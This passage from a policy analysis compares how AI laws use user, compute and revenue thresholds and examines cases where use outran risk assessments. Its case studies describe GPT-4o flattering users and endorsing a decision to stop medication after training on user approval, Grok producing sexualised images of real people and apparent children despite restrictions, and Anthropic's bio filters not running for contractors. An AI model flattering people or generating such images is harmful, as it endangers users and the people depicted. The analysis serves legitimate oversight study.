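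Lawyers could also dispute whether reach alone is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which suggests that a mediocre model can't pose one however popular it is. But Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model should count if it has such capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. The recital also allows thresholds to take into account the number of users a model may affect (copy published by the Future of Life Institute). *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, concludes that a reach criterion is legally feasible, though a provider designated on reach alone would surely cite the Act's definition to argue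 otherwise.

### How Röttger and colleagues would count users

The same study is the most detailed attempt to turn "reach" into something a regulator could measure. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. It excludes people who only read an article the chatbot wrote, because counting them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

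Under the proposal, each company that offers a model to users would send the regulator a monthly file with three numbers per model:

- registered users of its apps and websites who sent more than N requests
- internet addresses that did so without registering
- users of its API who did so

The regulator would add up the reports for each model across all companies. Röttger and colleagues leave N open but want it above one, to exclude people who try a model only once. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and a much higher threshold, in the millions, for reach to count towards systemic risk. Because nobody knows how users are spread across models, they suggest that reporting could begin several months before the regulator sets either threshold.

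This design addresses a well-known gap in API figures. If a company builds an app for five million people on another firm's model, the model's developer sees only one API customer. Under the proposal, the app's owner would report the five million users, and the regulator would add them to the model's total. Companies that host downloadable models for others would also report their users. Only people who run their own copy would not be counted, and the researchers expect them to be too few to matter.

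They are probably right about that for bias, the harm they have in mind. A model that slants its answers on climate change or gender does little damage in one conversation, but it may shift public opinion across millions of them. The omission is more serious for deliberate misuse, because an attacker has good reason to run a private copy and a few attackers are enough to cause harm.

Agents are a larger problem for user counts. Röttger and colleagues reject a count of API calls because one user may make many of them. That makes sense when the harm is influence on people, since a thousand answers to one person can sway only that person. With agents, however, every call is another chance of failure, and a customer who sends 20 million requests a month would count as one user, the same as a customer who sends 20.

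The AI Act addresses agents through the capabilities of the underlying model. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated. These criteria identify models that could power many agents, but they do not measure how many agents are running.

### Scale of use in the Code of Practice

Once a model has the systemic-risk label, its developer must assess the risk, and most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the numbers of business users and end users among the possible sources of systemic risk, and it counts end users of other companies' products built on the model. Signatories should therefore consider scale, but the chapter doesn't require a forecast of usage volume or specify how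 cautious such a forecast should be.

Röttger and colleagues found that reach had no prominent role in the third draft. The drafters had deliberately focused the main list of risks on those specific to high-impact capabilities and left discrimination and harm to democratic processes for secondary consideration.

The code is more useful on when to reassess. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, a developer runs light evaluations at chosen trigger points during development, fully assesses the model before release, monitors it afterwards, and fully assesses it again before each update of the model report, in which it explains to the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable. User access is one of the code's examples of a trigger point. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think this justification no longer holds, for instance because the model's use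 has changed materially. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code sets no numerical threshold for a material change. If a developer assumed ten million users and has thirty million four months later, it has good reason under the code to reassess, but it could argue that its users are doing the same things as before. The regulator could challenge that argument only if the developer's report had stated the assumption of ten million users.

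### ChatGPT and the 45 million users

The strictest rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or roughly one person in ten according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Providers count their own users over six months and publish the average. The rest of the process can take a long time, as it did for ChatGPT.

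| Six months ending | ChatGPT search, average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. ChatGPT was just under the threshold in March 2025 and far above it in the next count, which OpenAI published that October. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still assessing the service in April 2026, when OpenAI reported 159 million users. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The stricter duties apply from the end of December, about 14 months after OpenAI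 first published a figure above the threshold. The latest count was four times the threshold.

Much of the delay was over how to classify ChatGPT. The DSA's top tier covers search engines and platforms on which people publish content, and ChatGPT is not obviously either. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) describes how such services blur the boundary between the two. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web.

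As a result, the count covers only people who use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call them "only a slice" of its EU users and note that the chat can work without searching. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, as a "related system" of the search engine. If so, the duty would cover more people than the count that triggers it, and an assessor who multiplied a failure rate by 185.6 million search users would leave out everyone who only chats.

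According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI must now assess risks to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, pay for independent yearly audits, and open data to approved researchers. It must also produce a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This last duty is the most useful for a fast-growing product because it doesn't depend on another six-month average of user numbers.

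PPC Land also points out that the Commission publishes providers' figures without endorsing how they were calculated. The method matters most near the threshold of 45 million users. Roblox declared 46.6 million, so a method that produced a figure 4% lower would have put it below the threshold. A service that falls below the threshold can lose its designation, as Stripchat did in 2025. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu two years before fining it €200 million for failing to assess risks from illegal products.

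A small AI product can also come under the rules if it is part of a large service. Because X was already designated a very large online platform, the Commission could open an investigation into its chatbot Grok in January 2026 without having to show that Grok itself had 45 million users. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also rely on designation, giving the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built into designated services. This changes little for ChatGPT, since the office also supervises most products whose maker built the underlying model. It matters more for a large platform that adds another company's model.

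### Tests in China, South Korea and the United States

China's rules for human-like AI services target chatbots that simulate a personality and form emotional bonds with users. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 requires providers to carry out a security assessment when they launch such a service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service.

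This draft comes closer than the other laws to what a risk assessor needs. The provider must do a first assessment without waiting for the service to grow, do a second when it grows, and describe the exposure. The low monthly threshold also suits the harm, since 100,000 people who confide in a chatbot every night may include many who are vulnerable. But the draft's numerical thresholds trigger an assessment only once, so a service that grows from 100,000 monthly users to 50 million crosses no further threshold.

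South Korea's AI Basic Act attaches a more modest requirement to size: a foreign company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of the revenue or user tests in the table. The user test averages daily users over the last three months of the previous year, so an app's rapid growth in February doesn't count until the following year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The law's safety duties depend on training compute rather than revenue or users.

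The American state laws don't set thresholds by number of users. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, but the report doesn't have to include how many people are expected to use the model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.

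New York amended its RAISE Act to match most of this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An auditor could in principle check a company's traffic figures, but the size tests don't require the company to produce any.

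Which companies a law covers depends on how it combines its thresholds as well as where it sets them. California's main duties apply only to companies with both high compute and high revenue. South Korea's rule for foreign companies applies to any that meet a revenue or user threshold, so each threshold covers some companies that the others miss.

### What each unit says about exposure

A model's training compute stays the same however much the model is used. It is a rough guide to capability, which may be a better measure than use for harms such as biological attacks, where a few capable attackers matter more than the amount of traffic. But compute is becoming a less accurate guide because developers now get strong performance from smaller models, partly by training them on the output of larger ones.

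A law could instead count the computation spent *running* a model, roughly two operations per parameter for each token. That total rises with use and includes API traffic and agents, but none of the thresholds in the table uses it. A more efficient model would seem less used while answering the same number of questions, and a regulator would still have no figures for private copies. But a provider can measure this computation from the first day, without having to decide who counts as a user.

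User counts measure exposure most closely for harms that affect people one at a time, such as bad medical advice. But they become available late, and they depend on whether the law counts the users of a service or of a model. The DSA counts users of a service, so OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without resetting the total. The AI Act regulates models, and each new model starts with no users. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in early September, with two other models in between, so a six-month average of each model's users would often have been ready only after a successor had replaced it.

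Revenue is easy to audit but only loosely related to use. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that advertising, which helps fund a free ChatGPT for more than a billion weekly users, had reached $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per user. At that rate, a company funded only by advertising could serve 500 million people a week before it reached California's $500 million revenue threshold. The rate should rise, as OpenAI was still extending its adverts to new countries. The companies with many users but too little revenue to be covered are mainly young ones. Google exceeds the threshold even though its Gemini app is free, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, and Google's parent company earns far more than $500 million from search.

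Revenue figures can also be out of date. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large developer under SB 53 until January 2028, and its traffic may have multiplied in those ten months.

### A companion app and a coding agent

Two hypothetical products show how much the results of user, compute and revenue tests can differ. The first is a free companion app with 60 million monthly users in the EU, made by a company that earns $40 million a year. Its model has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The second is a coding agent whose model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer earns $2 billion a year and sells the agent only through an API, to 2,000 businesses in the EU.

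| Test | Companion app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 operations | Below | Above |
| Annex XIII, 10,000 business users | Below | Below |
| DSA, 45 million monthly users | Above, if the law covers it | Below |
| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million | Below on both | Above on both |

If each of the app's 60 million users holds 30 conversations a month and one conversation in 100,000 includes dangerous advice, there are 18,000 failures a month. If the app neither searches the web nor lets people publish content, it is probably neither a search engine nor a platform under the DSA, so its number of users triggers no obligations under that law. The Commission could still designate the model under Annex XIII because of its many end users, but would then face the argument about whether reach is enough. If the company added web search and most users tried it each month, the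 app could qualify as a very large search engine, although the dangerous conversations would not change.

The coding agent exceeds both compute thresholds, and its developer has full duties in the EU and California. The agent has few users by any count. But if each of the 2,000 businesses has 50 programmers whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, as in the previous section's example, the total is a billion actions a day. At that example's failure rate, 10,000 of those actions go seriously wrong. The developer's duties don't depend on the number of actions, and they would be the same if the agent had ten customers.

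### The case for simple thresholds

Defenders of simple thresholds can accept all of this, because a threshold only has to decide who must do a risk assessment. A crude number that is easy to check may do that better than a precise one that is open to legal dispute. The ten months between ChatGPT's filing and its designation show how long a decision can take when the test leaves room for argument. A compute threshold also lets companies know whether they will be covered before they spend money on training, and it exempts small firms and academics whose models are far below it.

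Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that adding a threshold for reach would bring more companies with weaker models under regulation, could distract regulators from the most dangerous capabilities, and would require staff who understand bias as well as weapons. They also concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider harms from wide use almost certain to be happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

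The defence justifies the choice of who gets assessed, but not leaving volume out of the assessment itself, which the American laws allow and the European code does little to prevent. It also doesn't justify collecting no figures from companies below the threshold, because a regulator that waits for a company to become large learns about its growth too late to act on it. Reporting costs much less than a full risk assessment, and as Röttger and colleagues note, most providers already track their users. A legislature could keep a simple compute test for the heavy duties and require a far larger group of companies to report monthly counts of users, along with agent actions or the compute used to run models. It would then have the data to set a usage threshold, which nobody has today.

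## Cases in which usage outran the risk assessment

An assessment can misjudge usage in three ways. People may use the product more than the assessor expected, so an acceptable failure rate produces too many failures. They may use it differently, so the tests cover the wrong conversations. Some may also reach the model by a route the assessor didn't count. Raising the volume forecast corrects only the first error. The five cases below involve all three, sometimes in combination.

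| Case | What the developer assessed beforehand | Volume assumed | Volume that came | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Known faults of a "research preview" | Staff guesses of up to 100,000 users in the first week | 1 million users in five days | More use |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Standard tests and a small user trial | None published | About 500 million weekly users | Different use |
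| GPT-5 in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Disallowed content, including self-harm | None published | Perhaps 500,000 users a week with signs of psychosis or mania | Different use |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | None published | Over 4 million images in nine days | More use and different use |
| Anthropic's contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Customers with approved exemptions from the filters | Up to 10,000 at one company, a few hundred elsewhere | About 50,000 more people | Uncounted use |

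### ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Similar models had been available to software developers for months, and many of its staff saw the chatbot as a modest step. The announcement warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes complied with harmful requests. OpenAI did not publish a system card or a forecast of use.

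Hao and Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article, that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users after five days, and UBS analysts estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI reported 100 million *weekly* users that November, a twelfth of the latest figure.

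Within a week, the number of users was ten times the highest guess. According to Hao and Warzel, the surge repeatedly crashed OpenAI's servers and its traffic-monitoring tool, so the company knew least about what users were doing during the period of fastest growth.

The early harms from ChatGPT were mostly modest. New York City's schools blocked it over fears of cheating. In March 2023, a software bug exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI did not say how many subscribers that was. At the end of the month, Italy's data-protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the service, and OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks to get it lifted. OpenAI published a long system card with its next model, GPT-4, but it didn't forecast the number of users either.

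### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

By April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, most of whom used GPT-4o. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong or at risk. Users posted replies in which it praised absurd business plans and a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

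*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing a model update. The automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update because users had responded well.

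A small trial can measure a common reaction accurately. Suppose 100,000 people received the new version for a week. If 3% more of them approved of its answers, the trial would almost certainly detect it. But if the update also led one user in 50,000 to make a dangerous decision, the trial would include about two such people, and comparing approval rates would not reveal them. Among 500 million weekly users, there would be 10,000 such people.

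A larger trial would have given OpenAI stronger evidence for the same wrong decision, because people tend to like flattery. The trial correctly showed that users preferred the update, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in The New York Times that they were also more likely to return to the chatbot each day. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as how often the model endorsed a harmful plan.

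OpenAI's training of the update also partly explains its popularity in the trial. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test then measured user approval, which was much the same standard that had distorted the model in training.

ChatGPT would have received 4 to 10 billion messages in four days if its daily volume was between its December 2024 and July 2025 levels, though some of those messages went to other models. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed. Earlier and later versions of GPT-4o also flattered users to some degree, so nobody can attribute a harm that appeared that spring to those four days without seeing the conversation itself.

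OpenAI attributed part of its mistake to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Even a perfect forecast of total messages would not have revealed this problem, because the share of messages in which flattery could do serious damage had grown. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

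### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

Before launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested how it handled self-harm, but not how it handled conversations in which a user seemed delusional or manic, or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports new tests for both problems. The August model gave acceptable answers in 27.3% of the mental-health cases and 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases. An updated version, deployed on 3 October, scored 92.6% and 97.6%.

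OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores don't mean that the model failed nearly three-quarters of users in crisis. For the same reason, the tests exaggerate the improvement. The failure rate fell by about 90% on the mental-health test and 95% on the emotional-reliance test, but the company estimated that unsatisfactory replies in real use fell by 65% to 80%.

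On the same day, OpenAI published an estimate of the exposure in a post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month. The table converts the post's percentages into counts and assumes that weekly messages were seven times the mid-2025 figure of 2.5 billion a day.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
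|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.75 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 8.75 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.25 million |

The rows can't be added together, since one person may show several of these signs. The two suicide figures also measure different things. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A yearly total can't be derived from a weekly one. If the same 1.2 million people appeared every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if entirely different people appeared each week, it would be 62 million.

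OpenAI made the estimates by writing definitions of each kind of distress with the help of clinicians and then using software to find conversations that matched. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that, with signs this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers a lot. The reason is that even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms when almost everyone it checks is well:

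measured share = (sensitivity × true share) + (false-alarm rate × share without the sign)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector finds. OpenAI did not publish values for these terms, so the figures in the next table are worked backwards from the measured 0.07%, with an assumed sensitivity of 70%.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Implied true share | Users a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 800,000 |
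| 3 in 10,000 | 0.057% | 460,000 |
| 6 in 10,000 | 0.014% | 110,000 |

A detector that wrongly flagged only six healthy users in 10,000 would have overstated the number of people in crisis fivefold, while one without false alarms would have understated it. Clinicians who judged whether a model's replies to such users were acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A high count also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some of its users would be in crisis in any given week even if ChatGPT didn't exist. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them told a chatbot about it in one week of that year, about 0.03% of adults would do so in an average week. If each mentioned it in six weeks, the figure would be about 0.16%, close to OpenAI's. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's users are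 worldwide and include teenagers, but it shows that ordinary rates of illness could account for OpenAI's whole figure.

They could also hide a real effect. If the chatbot worsened the condition of 1% of the 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 5,600 people a week, far too few to change the total noticeably. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such cases suggest that harm occurs but don't show how often, because reporters find the people who come forward. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the model and compare them, or follow the same people over time.

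The counts are useful for a risk assessment even without a known cause, because they estimate how many people could receive a bad answer. During the seven weeks between the August and October versions, about half a million people a week (0.07% of roughly 700 million users) were having such conversations with a model whose handling of them nobody had tested before release. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

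### Grok's image editing on X

OpenAI could at least count its users, but an image editor can harm people who have never used it. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. People could also reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it. Thousands asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly, where others saw them and copied the request.

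The danger was already known. In August 2025, The Verge had reported that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity. But xAI's published risk framework dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company released no forecast of how many images people would edit or what share would be sexual.

According to The New York Times, Grok posted about 300,000 images in the nine days before xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days. A forecast based on the earlier period would have been too low by a factor of about 14. Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

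| Who counted | Period | Estimate | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| The New York Times | 9 days to 8 January | At least 1.8 million, of women only | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days to 8 January | About 3 million | 273,000 |

The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and used software to classify them. About 65% were sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. The sampling error is less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure much more, and probably explains much of the gap between this estimate and the newspaper's, which covered only women and was deliberately cautious. The group did not examine the users' requests, so its total includes pictures of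 people who had agreed and people who don't exist, and is not a count of victims.

Its estimate for children is less precise but concerns a more serious harm. About 100 images in the sample appeared to show a sexualised child, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. All three estimates cover only what Grok posted on X and leave out images that people made privately in Grok's own app.

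X made two main changes, which affected different factors in the risk estimate. On 9 January 2026 it allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok on X. This reduced usage, although the separate app remained open to non-subscribers, but it did not lower the failure rate, because subscribers could still get the same pictures. The second change was aimed at the failure rate. On 14 January X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters tested Grok after the changes, in many cases telling it that the person pictured had not consented, and reported that it still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round.

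Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. It is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before deploying them, as the Digital Services Act requires.

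During the episode, people used Grok more than expected and also used it differently. The editing button made each request easier, which raised the volume, and people learned a particular use from the public replies, which raised the share of requests that were abusive. If that share had risen from a hypothetical 10% before the surge to about 40% during it, the number of abusive images would have grown by a factor of 56, compared with 14 if the share had stayed the same. A company that tested Grok on a fixed set of prompts would have seen no change.

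### Anthropic's contractors without biological filters

Anthropic's biological filters are blocking classifiers, programs that check a conversation and stop the model from helping with a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, and its safeguards plan already allowed exemptions for some users. In its February 2026 risk report, the company counted the exempt customers, as described above, and listed "manual vetting" of exempt users among its protections. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

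The count left out contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, who hold conversations with the models and rate their answers. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's reporting on the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

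The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. Without that record, a sudden increase in dangerous questions would have produced no warning, and staff could find such questions only by going back to the transcripts.

The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, far fewer than a popular chatbot does. The number of contractors and the quality of their vetting mattered more than this volume. The contractors outnumbered the largest stated group of exempt users five to one, and outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. The Next Web quotes the company as saying that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in its threat model. At the rate of one dangerous person in 100,000 used above for exempt customers, the 50,000 contractors would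 include 0.5 such people on average. Weak screening would raise that figure, particularly if an attacker deliberately sought the job. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker probably could have got hired, for example as a red-teamer.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

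- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system.
- About 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

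The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job, so an attacker in that role would have been the hardest to detect, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Finding no problem in the 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with problems in up to about 9% of the group, or 34 transcripts. Reading the other 348 would have taken little effort compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

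The argument from short conversations also has a gap, because somebody could spread one project over many conversations that each looked harmless. The argument assumes, as ai.rud.is notes, that an attacker needs help over weeks, but the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges over the period, far more than the "dozens" in Anthropic's February report. To rule out a project spread this way, a reviewer would have to group the transcripts by person and read them together.

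Anthropic revised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", a correction separate from the higher rating it gave misalignment in August. The evidence supports keeping the change modest, since the review found no attacker. The company also said the discovery made it think other, similar gaps were more likely. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry, and objects less to the mistake than to how long it lasted and how many people it reached.

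The developer lacked a basic count of the people involved for longer in this case than in any of the other four. Yet this count may have been the easiest to get, because Anthropic's vendors were paying these people and its servers were processing their requests. A company can look for such gaps by comparing all the traffic its models handle with the traffic that passes through its filters. Here the difference would have been about 400,000 exchanges a day for eleven months.

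## How to bound usage volume and when to revise the bound

Anthropic could have counted its contractors from records it already had, but no records of future use exist yet, so an assessor has to work out a figure from a physical limit, a restriction on access or a forecast. A conservative bound is one that actual use is unlikely to exceed before the next assessment.

### Where a bound can come from

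A developer can't serve more tokens than its computers can process, so computing capacity sets a hard limit on usage. The assessor has to convert that limit from tokens into the unit in which harm occurs, such as agent actions. Google's API traffic of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute comes to about 46 trillion a day, which is enough for about 9 billion agent actions at 5,000 tokens each, or 92 billion at 500 tokens each. A cautious assessor uses the smallest plausible number of tokens per action. Capacity also rises when the developer rents more chips or reduces the computation needed per token, so the bound should use the capacity planned for the end of the period it covers.

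Limits on access give a much lower bound. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted individual employees of large organisations, rather than whole organisations, from its biological filters, so the exempt people can be counted. Counting customers is less useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, any of which could run thousands of agents. A cap on the number of customers therefore bounds agent actions only if each customer's agent actions are also limited.

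A limit also has to be enforced. Anthropic's February risk report describes regular tests that send identical prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service to check that the filters block the same content on each. The Next Web reported that, at that time, the filters were not running for about 50,000 contractors.

Where no limit applies, the assessor has to forecast growth and add a margin. Past growth gives some idea of how large the margin should be. ChatGPT search's monthly users in the EU rose 3.7-fold between the October 2024 and March 2025 counts, and another 2.9-fold by the next count. Allowing for fourfold growth each time would have covered both increases. But growth rates from established products are a poor guide to new features. The same allowance would have been too small for Grok's image editing, which grew about 14-fold from one nine-day period to the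 next.

For a new feature, the developer can instead release in stages, with a cap on the number of users that serves as the bound for each stage. The developer checks what happens before raising the cap. This assumes that early users resemble later ones and that the developer finds failures before the next stage begins. Both assumptions are doubtful for harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

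### From tolerable failures to clean trials

Write F for the number of failures a year that the assessor would tolerate and V for the bound on yearly exposure. The highest acceptable failure rate is F/V, and by the rule of three the number of clean trials needed to establish it is

n ≈ 3V/F

Suppose people ask a chatbot about medicine doses in 100 million conversations a year, and the assessor would tolerate 100 dangerous answers a year. The table shows what a test must establish, at 95% confidence, under different hypothetical bounds on usage volume.

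| Basis of the bound | Conversations about doses a year | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of a capped release | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Current use | 100 million | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Fourfold growth | 400 million | 1 in 4 million | 12 million |
| Computing capacity | 2 billion | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |

If the developer tests only for current use and use then quadruples, its 3 million clean trials are consistent with up to 400 dangerous answers a year. A single failure during the test raises the 95% upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 19 million trials to cover fourfold growth.

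If each simulated conversation costs one cent, 12 million of them cost $120,000, which a large developer can easily afford. It is much harder to write 12 million conversations that differ in the ways real ones do.

For graver harms, the required tests become too large to run. If the assessor would tolerate only one failure a century (F = 0.01), the fourfold bound requires 120 billion trials without a failure, or 300 times the yearly exposure. For any tolerance below three failures a year, the test has to be larger than a year of real use. Developers then have to rely on forecasts from the riskiest queries, several layers of safeguards or restricted access.

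The same formula shows how fast a staged release can grow. If F is now the number of failures tolerable in one stage, a stage of n checked conversations without a failure justifies a next stage of nF/3 conversations. With a tolerance of 100, each stage can be 33 times as large as the last. With a tolerance of three, the stages can't grow. Staging therefore works for harms that society accepts in small numbers, but a stage without failures is little evidence about whether a catastrophe will occur in the next.

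### Triggers for reassessment

A developer needs time to react before use reaches the bound. If a reassessment takes a month and use doubles every three months, use will grow by 26% during that month, so the reassessment should start before use passes 79% of the bound. During the Grok surge, use was in effect doubling every two or three days, which was too fast for human review, so only an automatic cap would have worked.

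A trigger based on total volume doesn't detect changes in who uses a model or what they use it for. OpenAI noticed only after the GPT-4o episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for personal advice. It could have set a trigger on the share of such conversations. If that share doubles while total traffic stays level, exposure to harmful flattery also doubles. A developer that decides to admit a new group of users, such as teenagers, should redo the assessment before they get access.

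The remaining trigger for revising the bound is a new product surface, a new place where people can reach the model, such as an app, an API or a button on a social network. According to Anthropic's February report, the company periodically lists its deployed models across surfaces and checks that its safeguards still work on each. This is the right kind of check, but it misses any surface left off the list.

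### Anthropic's usage thresholds

Anthropic's public overview of its safety practices says that "capability and usage thresholds" determine which safeguards it needs. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four such thresholds. Three depend on model capabilities: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, replacing the rare experts needed to make novel ones, and automating research.

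Only the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings depends on use. It covers systems that are "highly relied on", can access much of an organisation's sensitive material, and could to some degree act independently and hide what they do. The policy doesn't quantify this reliance, although it does quantify the threshold for automated research. A model crosses the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

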